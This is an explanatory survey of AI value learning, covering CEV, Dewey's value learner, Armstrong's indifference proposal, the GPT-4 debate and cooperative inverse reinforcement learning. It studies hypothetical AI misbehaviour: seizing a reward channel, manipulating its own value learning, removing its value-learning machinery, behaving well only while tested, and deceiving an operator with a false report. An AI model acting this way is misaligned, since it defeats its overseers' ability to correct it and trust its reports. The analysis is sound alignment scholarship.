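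Sometimes a programmer thinks something is a good idea without being sure why. Yudkowsky called such a judgement an anchor. The system would treat it as a sign of reasons that nobody has yet identified. If the programmer's stated argument turned out to be bad, the system would look for a better one before dropping the conclusion.

To do this, the system needs a criterion for which shapers to keep. Yudkowsky argued that people's moral views already include judgements about this, since most people disapprove of rationalisation and of conclusions that rest on false beliefs. He also thought people justify themselves in terms others can accept, so two AIs that learned the justifications of two different people would end up closer to each other than the two people are. He supported this with arguments about evolution and debate, but had no experimental evidence.

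The answer is less certain for Ruth's snacks than for the programmer's false belief. Ruth wanted to resist temptation when she placed her Sunday order, but hunger influences what she buys on weekdays. Most people would probably say the Sunday order is the better guide, but a system that relies on this judgement is using an opinion about Ruth that she may not share.

### Dewey's value learner

In 2011 Daniel Dewey turned the idea of an uncertain goal into a formula in the conference paper "Learning What to Value". He argued against building advanced AI as a reward maximiser, an agent that chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward signals. Programmers can make useful work the easiest way to get rewards, but the work is only a means for the agent, so if it finds a way to get the signals without the work, it will take it. Soares made the same objection, writing that such a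 system would behave as intended only until it could gain control of its reward channel.

Dewey replaced the rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Since nobody knows how to write down the right function, he gave the agent a pool of candidates. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

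The terms are as follows:

- h is a complete history, from the agent's first observation to some final time.
- P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and that the agent now does a.
- U(h) is the score that a candidate utility function U gives the history.
- P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything that happens in the history.

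The inner sum averages one history's score across all the candidates. The outer sum averages the results over all the histories that might follow from the action.

Suppose a drone is bringing Ruth a sandwich, and she is equally likely to be at home or at her office. One candidate utility function gives 1 for delivery to her home, and the other gives 1 for delivery to her office. Asking her where she is reduces utility by 0.1. If the drone asks, it always learns which function is right and delivers there, so asking has an expected utility of 0.9. Guessing has an expected utility of 0.5, so the drone asks.

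The drone asks only because the formula uses P(U | h), the probabilities at the end of each history. If it judged its future deliveries by its present probabilities instead, it would still expect to hear where Ruth is and to go there, but it would give only half credit for going to either place. Asking would then be worth 0.4, so the drone would guess.

The formula does not specify where P(U | h) comes from. Once the programmers have chosen these probabilities, they can work out the inner sum for every history and write the result as a single function, V(h). The agent then maximises the expected value of V. Whether it learns what people value therefore depends entirely on how the programmers choose P(U | h). If they always assign probability 1 to the utility function that counts reward signals, the agent is again a reward maximiser.

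The Boltzmann formula could supply some of these probabilities, if the programmers assumed that people's errors fit it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning later offered another source, a model of a person who knows that the machine is learning. In either case, the programmers' prior would still determine the relative probabilities of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 21*, notes for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), also asked why anyone should expect the pool to contain an adequate function.

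### The incentive to steer one's own learning

An agent that learns its goals while it works can influence what it learns. Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) lists some ways to do this. An agent that learns by questioning people could ask when they are tired, or use leading questions. It could also exploit differences in how people judge similar cases. Many people approve of diverting a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several, but not of pushing someone in front of it to save the others, so an agent could ask about whichever case gets the answer that suits its goals. In an extreme case, it could take over the channel that carries people's answers and answer its own questions.

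Armstrong's main example is "Cake or Death", named after a comedy sketch. An agent assigns equal probability to two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if the corresponding goal is correct. The agent can ask which goal is correct before it acts.

| How the agent reasons | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
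|---|---|---|
| It judges its later actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges its later actions by the values it will have then | 2 | 1.5 |
| It does the same, but already knows that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 1.5 because it is only half convinced that deaths are good. In the top row, it makes the same mistake as the drone that guesses. Dewey's formula (middle row) avoids that mistake.

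In the bottom row, the agent knows that if it asks, it will end up wanting cakes, and it can bake only one. So it prefers to stay undecided and cause three deaths. If cakes were the easier option, it would want to ask, and would even give something up to hear the answer.

This is strange behaviour for an agent that treats the answer as evidence. If I know that a reliable friend would tell me the shop is closed, I should already believe it is closed. The agent can stay undecided only because its rules let the answer make cakes right, when the answer should only reveal that they are right. Yudkowsky's external referent was meant to prevent this, but Dewey's formula allows it, because the programmers can make P(U | h) depend on the history in any way they like.

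Armstrong proposed a condition that he called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the average of the probabilities it expects to give a utility function afterwards must equal the probability it gives that function now. He then found a loophole. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If it expects to hear that the harder option is the right one, it will avoid asking, because its expected utility would fall from 1.5 to 1. Yet cake and death each remain 50% likely on average, so the condition is satisfied. To close the loophole, Armstrong required the condition to hold given any fact h:

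E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h) for every action a.

An agent that meets this condition and judges its future actions by its future values has no reason to manipulate what it learns. But Armstrong said it wasn't clear how to design one, and he suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful.

His more practical remedy was to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent receives an authorised signal to switch from utility function u to utility function v, its new utility becomes

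v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails),

plus a constant left over from earlier switches. Suppose the agent could expect 3 by continuing to pursue u and 1 by pursuing v. After the switch it expects 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, exactly what it would have expected without the switch. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the signal or by provoking it.

The drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for its future values. Until the switch, it behaves as if it will pursue u for ever. A helper that will switch from buying crisps to buying nuts tomorrow would throw away every packet of nuts in the building today to get one extra packet of crisps. Armstrong called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but admitted it might be undesirable. The agent may also neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it.

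Indifference also gives the agent no incentive to learn. Programmers could add one, and Armstrong thought they could calculate its effects precisely, but it would again give the agent a reason to influence what it is taught. He regarded making the agent converge on good values as a separate and much bigger problem.

### The sealed envelope

Bostrom's book has a simpler picture of a value learner. Someone writes down a set of values, seals them in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realising those values. The AI doesn't know what they are, but it can make reasonable guesses from what it knows about people. For example, a person is much more likely to have written about reducing suffering than about covering lakes with plastic bags. The AI could realise almost any set of values better if it knew what they were, so it has a reason to investigate.

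The AI also has nothing to gain by forging a new letter, as long as its goal refers to the one the person originally sealed. *Superintelligence 21* makes a similar point about an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reward maximiser might try to get the owner to say that word as often as possible, whereas a value learner would treat the word as evidence about its actual goal, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the evidence less reliable.

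One participant in the discussion objected that a machine that learns from examples might conclude that "friendly" actions are those that make its owner say "friendly", which fits the examples just as well. Someone replied that the machine would avoid this mistake if it believed that the owner's words report whether an action is friendly rather than make it friendly. That seems right, but the programmers would have to give the machine this belief or make sure that it learned it.

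Human values are not written down anywhere for an AI to look up, so the programmers need some other way to define what it is trying to find out. Bostrom discussed several. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would pursue whatever the programmers' words refer to. Christiano suggested using the values that a simulated person would report after receiving vast computing power and the ability to create copies of himself. Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" proposal was to have the AI pursue whatever AIs elsewhere in the universe value, in case some of their creators had solved the problem.

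Programmers could also define the contents as the values that best explain how people behave, but then several different letters could fit equally well.

Christiano later proposed an AI with no such goal. For each possible action, it would estimate how highly a human overseer would rate the action after thinking at length, then take the one with the highest expected rating. It might miss good actions whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. In chess, for instance, it would make the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

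### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

In "The Value Learning Problem", the last of six reports on MIRI's research agenda (*New report*, 2015), Soares warned that a system may understand people's wishes without pursuing them, and that it might also resist learning better values. His example is a system that currently gives high ratings to futures full of animatronic figures that imitate happiness. It can predict that more training would lower those ratings and lead it to make fewer figures. If it can remove the part of itself that learns values, it may do so, because that leads to the future it now rates most highly.

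Soares also doubted that a system could easily learn the right ratings from labelled examples. He retold a well-known parable about a program that seemed to recognise tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny one, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a set of examples might include many happy people but no imitations of them, because nobody thought to say that imitations don't count.

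A careful system would notice such gaps and ask about them, but it might ask about the unimportant ones first. Soares imagined a system that spends one week asking whether people care about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether the happy figures need brains only after its programmers have lost interest.

Labels can also lose their meaning as the system learns. Suppose programmers train a system to make diamond, labelling each example according to how many carbon atoms are bonded to four others. The system then develops a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Unless it works out that the programmers' "carbon atoms" are atoms with six protons, it may find no diamond anywhere and become indifferent between nearly all outcomes.

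These difficulties led Soares to consider systems that build a model of their operator and use it to infer the operator's preferences. He counted inverse reinforcement learning as an early version of this approach but thought it left out part of the problem. In his example, the operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and use what it saves to improve the operator's life. If the operator believes the report, he may prefer what he sees in the second case, although he would be horrified to learn the truth.

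A system that serves its operator's preferences might change them into something easier to satisfy. Soares pointed out that programmers can't prevent this by forbidding the system to influence the operator, because any question it asks will influence him a little.

The programmers also could not rely on tests to find out what the system's goals are. A system that knows its operators are watching and would disapprove of its goals may behave well until they release it.

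### Do language models refute the early warnings?

By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually followed the intention behind an instruction. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had thought. He distinguished three achievements:

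- An AI understands what people value, but perhaps keeps this to itself.
- People have a function they can consult, which tells them how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
- An AI cares about what that function measures.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a sufficiently advanced AI to understand human values. He also accepted that GPT-4 does not show how to make an AI care about them. But he claimed that MIRI had expected the function to be hard to build as well, and that GPT-4 came close to providing it.

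Barnett drew his evidence from MIRI's own writing. In a 2017 talk, Soares told the story of Mickey Mouse as a sorcerer's apprentice, who tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flood. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail at such a task. He also quoted Rob Bensinger, another member of MIRI, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early.

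In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them a small target. Programmers have to get a great deal of detail into what the AI prefers, not just into what it predicts. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

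Soares replied that the hard part of specifying values is picking out concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, not knowing to call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Bensinger said GPT-4 would justify much more optimism only if someone could explain how to use its abilities to make a superintelligence safe. One commenter compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger to ask what is good, and said neither solves alignment. Others thought the comparison was unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it.

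Knowledge may well be easier to produce in an AI than motivation. False beliefs about people lead to bad predictions, so training tends to correct those beliefs, but wrong preferences need not make the predictions worse. Some commenters questioned whether the two are so clearly separate in a language model. One asked how anybody knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly defended MIRI's position, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the question was whether more powerful systems would do so robustly, and said he would be more optimistic if models could, without external filters, resist users' attempts to talk them out of their rules.

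Soares's 2015 report supports both sides. His example of a system that asks about wind before it asks about brains now looks too pessimistic, since a language model can easily say which of the two matters more to people. But a page later he wrote that an AI with a good enough model of people might already have the information to answer this, and that the difficulty would be getting it to use that information correctly. Barnett therefore seems right that one difficulty on MIRI's list turned out to be smaller than expected, but his evidence doesn't address another on the same list, which was making a system act on what it knows.

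A function as reliable as an ordinary person may also not be good enough. Hibbard's happy-face recogniser might have worked well on the faces people normally see, with the animatronic figures appearing only when a powerful system searched for the highest score. A system searching for outcomes that GPT-4 rates highly could likewise find ones that GPT-4 rates too highly. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and noted that Yudkowsky's early essays asked only for the judgements a person would actually make. Some of the disagreement may come from different uses of "human values", since MIRI's writers sometimes meant what people would want if they knew and understood much more, which Yudkowsky called Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

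A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, asks whether AIs could be safe even if their motives were quite unlike ours. Its author, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, was more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs smarter than people could have strange motives and still turn down chances to take power. The author still thought relying on this would be extremely dangerous, and wanted any developers who had to try it with early systems to move quickly to something safer.

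## When the observed person knows the machine is learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats a person much like a foraging bee, which acts without caring what an observer will conclude. But if Ruth knows that an office robot is watching her to learn what she wants, she may change her behaviour to help it learn faster. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that researchers should expect this and design for it. They had two complaints about classical IRL.

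One concern was that a robot should not adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that watches Ruth in the morning can work out that she wants coffee, but she has no use for a robot that wants coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot a value learner that always aims to maximise Ruth's reward.

The other complaint was that classical IRL assumes the observed person is doing the task efficiently, and watching someone work efficiently can be a poor way to learn. If Ruth makes coffee as fast as she can, the robot won't find out where the spare coffee is or what happens to a pot left on the hotplate. It would learn more if she showed it these things and it asked questions and practised, even if its first attempts were bad.

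### One reward and two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the observer and the observed person with two players in a game, now often called an assistance game. It has the parts of a Markov decision process, plus a second set of actions and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. It goes as follows:

- Chance picks a starting state and a parameter θ, using probabilities that both players know.
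- The human sees θ and the robot does not.
- At every step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are their actions.

An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards. The rewards don't have to include a bonus for teaching or learning. Ruth gains from teaching whenever a better-informed robot would bring her more reward than she gives up by teaching it.

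Alan Fern and colleagues had studied a similar problem, in which an assistant helps someone whose goal it can't observe. They modelled the person as part of the environment, so the person in their model had no incentive to teach the assistant.

Games in which both players have private information are extremely hard to solve, because each must reason about everything the other may have seen. In this game, the only private information is θ. This let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a problem for a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "buy nuts if you prefer nuts, and otherwise buy crisps". The human's action then gives the coordinator evidence about θ.

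The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose agent can't see the whole state. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of the reward parameter θ. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current world state and its probabilities for θ, without remembering earlier moves.

With 3 human actions and 10 possible reward parameters, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid this exponential growth, which also let them drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

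The game leaves out much of the difficulty of saying what one wants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient pair of players might transmit θ from the human to the robot and then solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Ruth can't do that because she has no list of numbers to transmit.

### When the best lesson is not the best action

In the 2016 paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Suppose the person is Ruth, who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, in any combination, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Ruth's actual θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

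| Ruth makes | Worth to her | The robot's average estimate of θ | The robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If Ruth were working alone, making two staples would be best. But if she does that, a robot that assumes she is working alone will conclude only that θ is below 0.5, so it will overestimate how much she prefers staples. By making one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

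Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) to her, and the mixed option is worth 51. She should therefore make one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would have reason to do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation on a grid. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. Each square's reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL. An "expert" person collected as much reward as possible, while a "teacher" chose the route τ that maximised

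φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) lists the route's feature totals, φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets the importance of teaching. In one case, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visited both good areas.

Over 500 random reward functions, robots with teachers very consistently lost less reward, inferred rewards more accurately and predicted behaviour better (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each measure). But the teachers were programs designed around the robot's method of learning, which an office worker would know much less about.

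The robot did best when it expected the person to be somewhat noisy. It learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random. If it expects perfection, many different rewards would predict the same route, so the teacher can't show which one is correct.

### A written reward as evidence

People also communicate goals by writing reward functions, and they make mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the reward its designer intended. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives the robot no reason to avoid it.

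They assumed that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. If w̃ is the list of weights she writes and w* is the list she intends, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of the route ξ that the robot takes in that environment when it follows w̃, and E is the average over its possible routes. β measures how good she is at designing rewards. There was no lava where Alice tested the robot, so a penalty for lava would have made no difference there. The robot can't infer from her silence that lava is harmless.

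The robot may still cross the lava even if it is uncertain about the reward for doing so. Suppose crossing could be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross if that saves time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. In simulations it entered lava much less often than a robot that maximised the reward as written. When two sensors that had given matching readings in training began to give conflicting ones, it also successfully headed for a target that both identified.

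The robot did less well in a harder test, where a classifier first labelled every square as one of the familiar terrains and could mistake lava for the target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs a good deal of information about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out a problem in which the robot is given the set of reward functions she was choosing from and how each would make it behave.

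The 2017 paper compares this inference to pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean, and cites the philosopher Paul Grice. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, the robot considers what else Alice could have written and whether she would have had any reason to write it.

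### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

A robot can interpret actions in the same way. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) simulates a kitchen in which a person wants soup but the robot expects her to want salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. If she had wanted salad and was choosing her actions to inform the robot, she would have added the spinach, so a pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, while a robot using standard IRL doesn't. With four recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person (β = 5), the pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for standard IRL. With a very unreliable person (β = 1), the figures fell to 29% and 24%.

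The person and the machine have to expect the same code for what the person's actions mean. If the person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, matching the colours works, but so does swapping them. Fisac and colleagues noted that people tend to settle on the obvious convention of matching the colours.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and must learn from a person's behaviour whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who is only trying to get somewhere, is equally likely to use either, while a teaching person always uses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

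Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person on the pavement. If it takes her to be literal, it lowers the probability to 1/3. If it takes her to be teaching, it concludes that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot can therefore become certain of something false when the person is literal, and a literal robot learns less than it could when she is teaching.

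Milli and Dragan proved that the first mistake always costs at least as much as the second in any game with a shared payoff. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff:

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher. The second follows from the assumption that teaching a literal robot works better than behaving literally with it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

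They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the proof predicts, robots inferred the rewards less accurately when they treated ordinary play as teaching than when they treated teaching as ordinary play. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

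Part of the reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the participants asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. But in simulations this mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy only to about 90%, too little to explain the result. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help. Milli and Dragan showed that such a model can even make inference worse, because it may be more accurate on actions that already reveal the goal but misjudge the ambiguous ones.

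Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots, arguing that they leave the person more control. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person moves first. If she wants the wide shape, she must build at the side, but if she wants the tall one, either position is equally good.

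Suppose the robot starts 80% sure that she wants the tall shape. If she builds at the side, a literal robot's confidence falls only to two-thirds, so it puts its block on top. If she builds on top, it puts its block at the side. Either way, she can't get the wide shape. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have built on top to make this clear, so it takes a block at the side as a request for the wide one.

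If 80% of people do want the tall shape, the chances of building the right one are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person teaches | 80% | 100% |
| The person doesn't teach | 80% | 60% |

The bottom right figure shows the mistake that Milli and Dragan warned about. Half of the literal people who want the tall shape build at the side and get the wide one from the pragmatic robot. But they could get the tall shape next time by building on top. Someone who wants the wide shape can never get it from the literal robot. The pragmatic robot therefore seems better for people who use it often enough to learn which way of building gets which shape. Milli and Dragan's participants could not learn this, because they did not interact with the robots.

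### Solving larger games

Until recently, researchers could solve only small assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The paper's algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan and the player's next actions, and uses these predictions to search ahead.

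With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too tall, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

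Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose a fixed model of the player before training the assistant. Models that assumed players build almost optimally predicted real players badly, so the researchers combined planning with imitation of recorded games. Using a fixed model makes the problem manageable, but the simulated player doesn't develop new ways of teaching as the assistant improves.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied players who have to learn to coordinate over many rounds. If the human and the machine both follow the paper's efficient algorithms, they earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint plan would have earned. The researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal,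 which most computer scientists doubt.

Language models let people and machines play this game through ordinary conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can ask the user questions. Much like Dewey's sandwich drone, it estimates how much an answer would improve its next action and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble to the user. In simulated cooking tasks, with examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant has not yet been tested with real users, and it looks only one step ahead.

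### What teaching can and cannot settle

Cooperation helps most when the observer hasn't seen the relevant choices. Ruth's moves between the open-plan office and the quiet room didn't show whether she would rather work in the open-plan office or go home. If she knows a manager needs to find out, she can say which she prefers, or pick up her coat if she wants to go home. Teaching can also help when two actions are equally good, as with the blocks, because the person can use the choice between them to show what they want.

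But she only has an incentive to teach what matters within the game. If nobody expects a new crisp recipe, she gains nothing by showing whether she buys nuts because she hates feeling sluggish or because she likes the taste. A game with one human player also doesn't help a friend decide whether she or her colleague wants the last packet more.

False beliefs remain a problem because the game assumes the human knows θ. If Ruth wrongly thinks a new brand of crisps won't make her sluggish, she may carefully teach the robot to buy it. A robot that assumes she is a well-informed teacher will be more confident in the wrong conclusion than one that had only seen her buy a packet.

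A shared reward doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep her informed, either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) considers games in which each player sees only part of the situation. It proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human can see, even when the human plays optimally.

The game also assumes that θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some human values can't be measured against each other, the utility function the robot is trying to estimate does not exist. Ruth's snacks raise a more ordinary version of this worry. She would teach the robot to buy nuts on Sunday evening and crisps at four o'clock on Monday. The robot could learn both lessons perfectly without learning which to follow.

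## What people choose and what they would want if better informed

Fred wants a diamond that he knows is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses this example to distinguish Fred's decision, to take box A, from his volition, to have box B. A person's volition, in this sense, is what they would want with more knowledge and thought.

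Fred is sincere in asking for box A, as Ruth was when she taught a robot to buy a brand of crisps she had misjudged. A machine that did what he asked would give him an empty box. Yudkowsky noted that a helper could instead advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside the boxes, give him box B anyway, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper could also let him make the mistake, so that he takes more care next time.

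### Four descriptions of one mistake

Yudkowsky gave four descriptions of what is wrong with handing Fred box A. They all favour box B, but they have different implications in another of his examples, in which Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he has to stop Steve from hurting people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve.

| Description | Fred and the diamond | Fred and Steve |
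|---|---|---|
| Another choice would make Fred happier | Box B would | Killing Steve may please Fred for as long as he hates him |
| Fred will predictably regret his choice | He will regret taking box A | He will regret the killing if his hatred fades, but perhaps not otherwise |
| Fred really wanted something else | He wanted the box with the diamond | He says he wants to protect people, but he wants Steve dead |
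| Fred would choose differently if he knew a simple fact | He would if he knew where the diamond was | He could know everything about Steve and still want to kill him |

Yudkowsky resolved the second case by considering Fred's other beliefs and wishes. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. He will eventually learn that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will keep growing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted to do. Yudkowsky therefore left the killing out of Fred's volition.

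This reasoning uses the second description, but only for one possible future Fred. We can also imagine a Fred whose hatred has grown and who regrets sparing Steve. He doesn't count because the present Fred doesn't want to become him. Volition therefore depends on what sort of person someone wants to be, as well as on facts about the world. By this standard, Ruth's Sunday order of nuts is a better guide than her weekday crisps if she wishes she didn't crave crisps, but not if she orders nuts only because she forgets, on Sundays, how much she enjoys crisps.

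### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed some rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, which he expected to replace with something better:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable a volition is. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can work out today.
- **Muddle** is how far a volition contradicts itself. Someone may be sure to reject a banana if they get one and to complain if they don't.
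- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a lot of education and argument, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

Fred's volition to have box B is a short distance away, since he would want that box as soon as he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky put Fred's volition not to kill Steve at a medium distance.

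Yudkowsky thought people should keep to short distances when they help each other, because they extrapolate badly and are too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. But he did not apply this rule to very powerful machines. He thought a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it because Fred insists, has not helped him. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says that its models should serve what people value, within boundaries the company sets, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value.

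### Why behaviour was not enough

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether he planned to extrapolate from trends in people's past and present wants. He answered that the AI would use a detailed model of each person's mind to estimate what that person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. He suggested that the AI might start from a complete readout of the person's brain.

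The case of Steve shows why he wanted this. A second Fred, who doesn't hate Steve but sincerely believes he is dangerous, might make the same plan and defend it in the same words. Learning that Steve is harmless would change the second Fred's mind but not the first's. An observer who only watches and listens may not be able to tell the two Freds apart, and so will not know what either would want on reflection.

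Even a perfect prediction of a person's behaviour would not be enough, because it would include their mistakes, as Christiano pointed out. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Muehlhauser and Williamson, Yudkowsky described how an AI might correct one kind of mistake. Suppose a man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The AI has to separate his values from his beliefs, replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and rerun its model of him, which then predicts that he would choose water.

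Yudkowsky expected this to be hard because an accurate model of how a person decides would be very messy. A brain scan might reveal causes that behaviour conceals, such as Fred's hatred, but it would not show which parts of the person's decision-making are values and which are mistakes.

### From one person to everyone

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's proposal for applying this to all of humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone might agree that an AI should not turn them into paperclips, but might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

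Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thought that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

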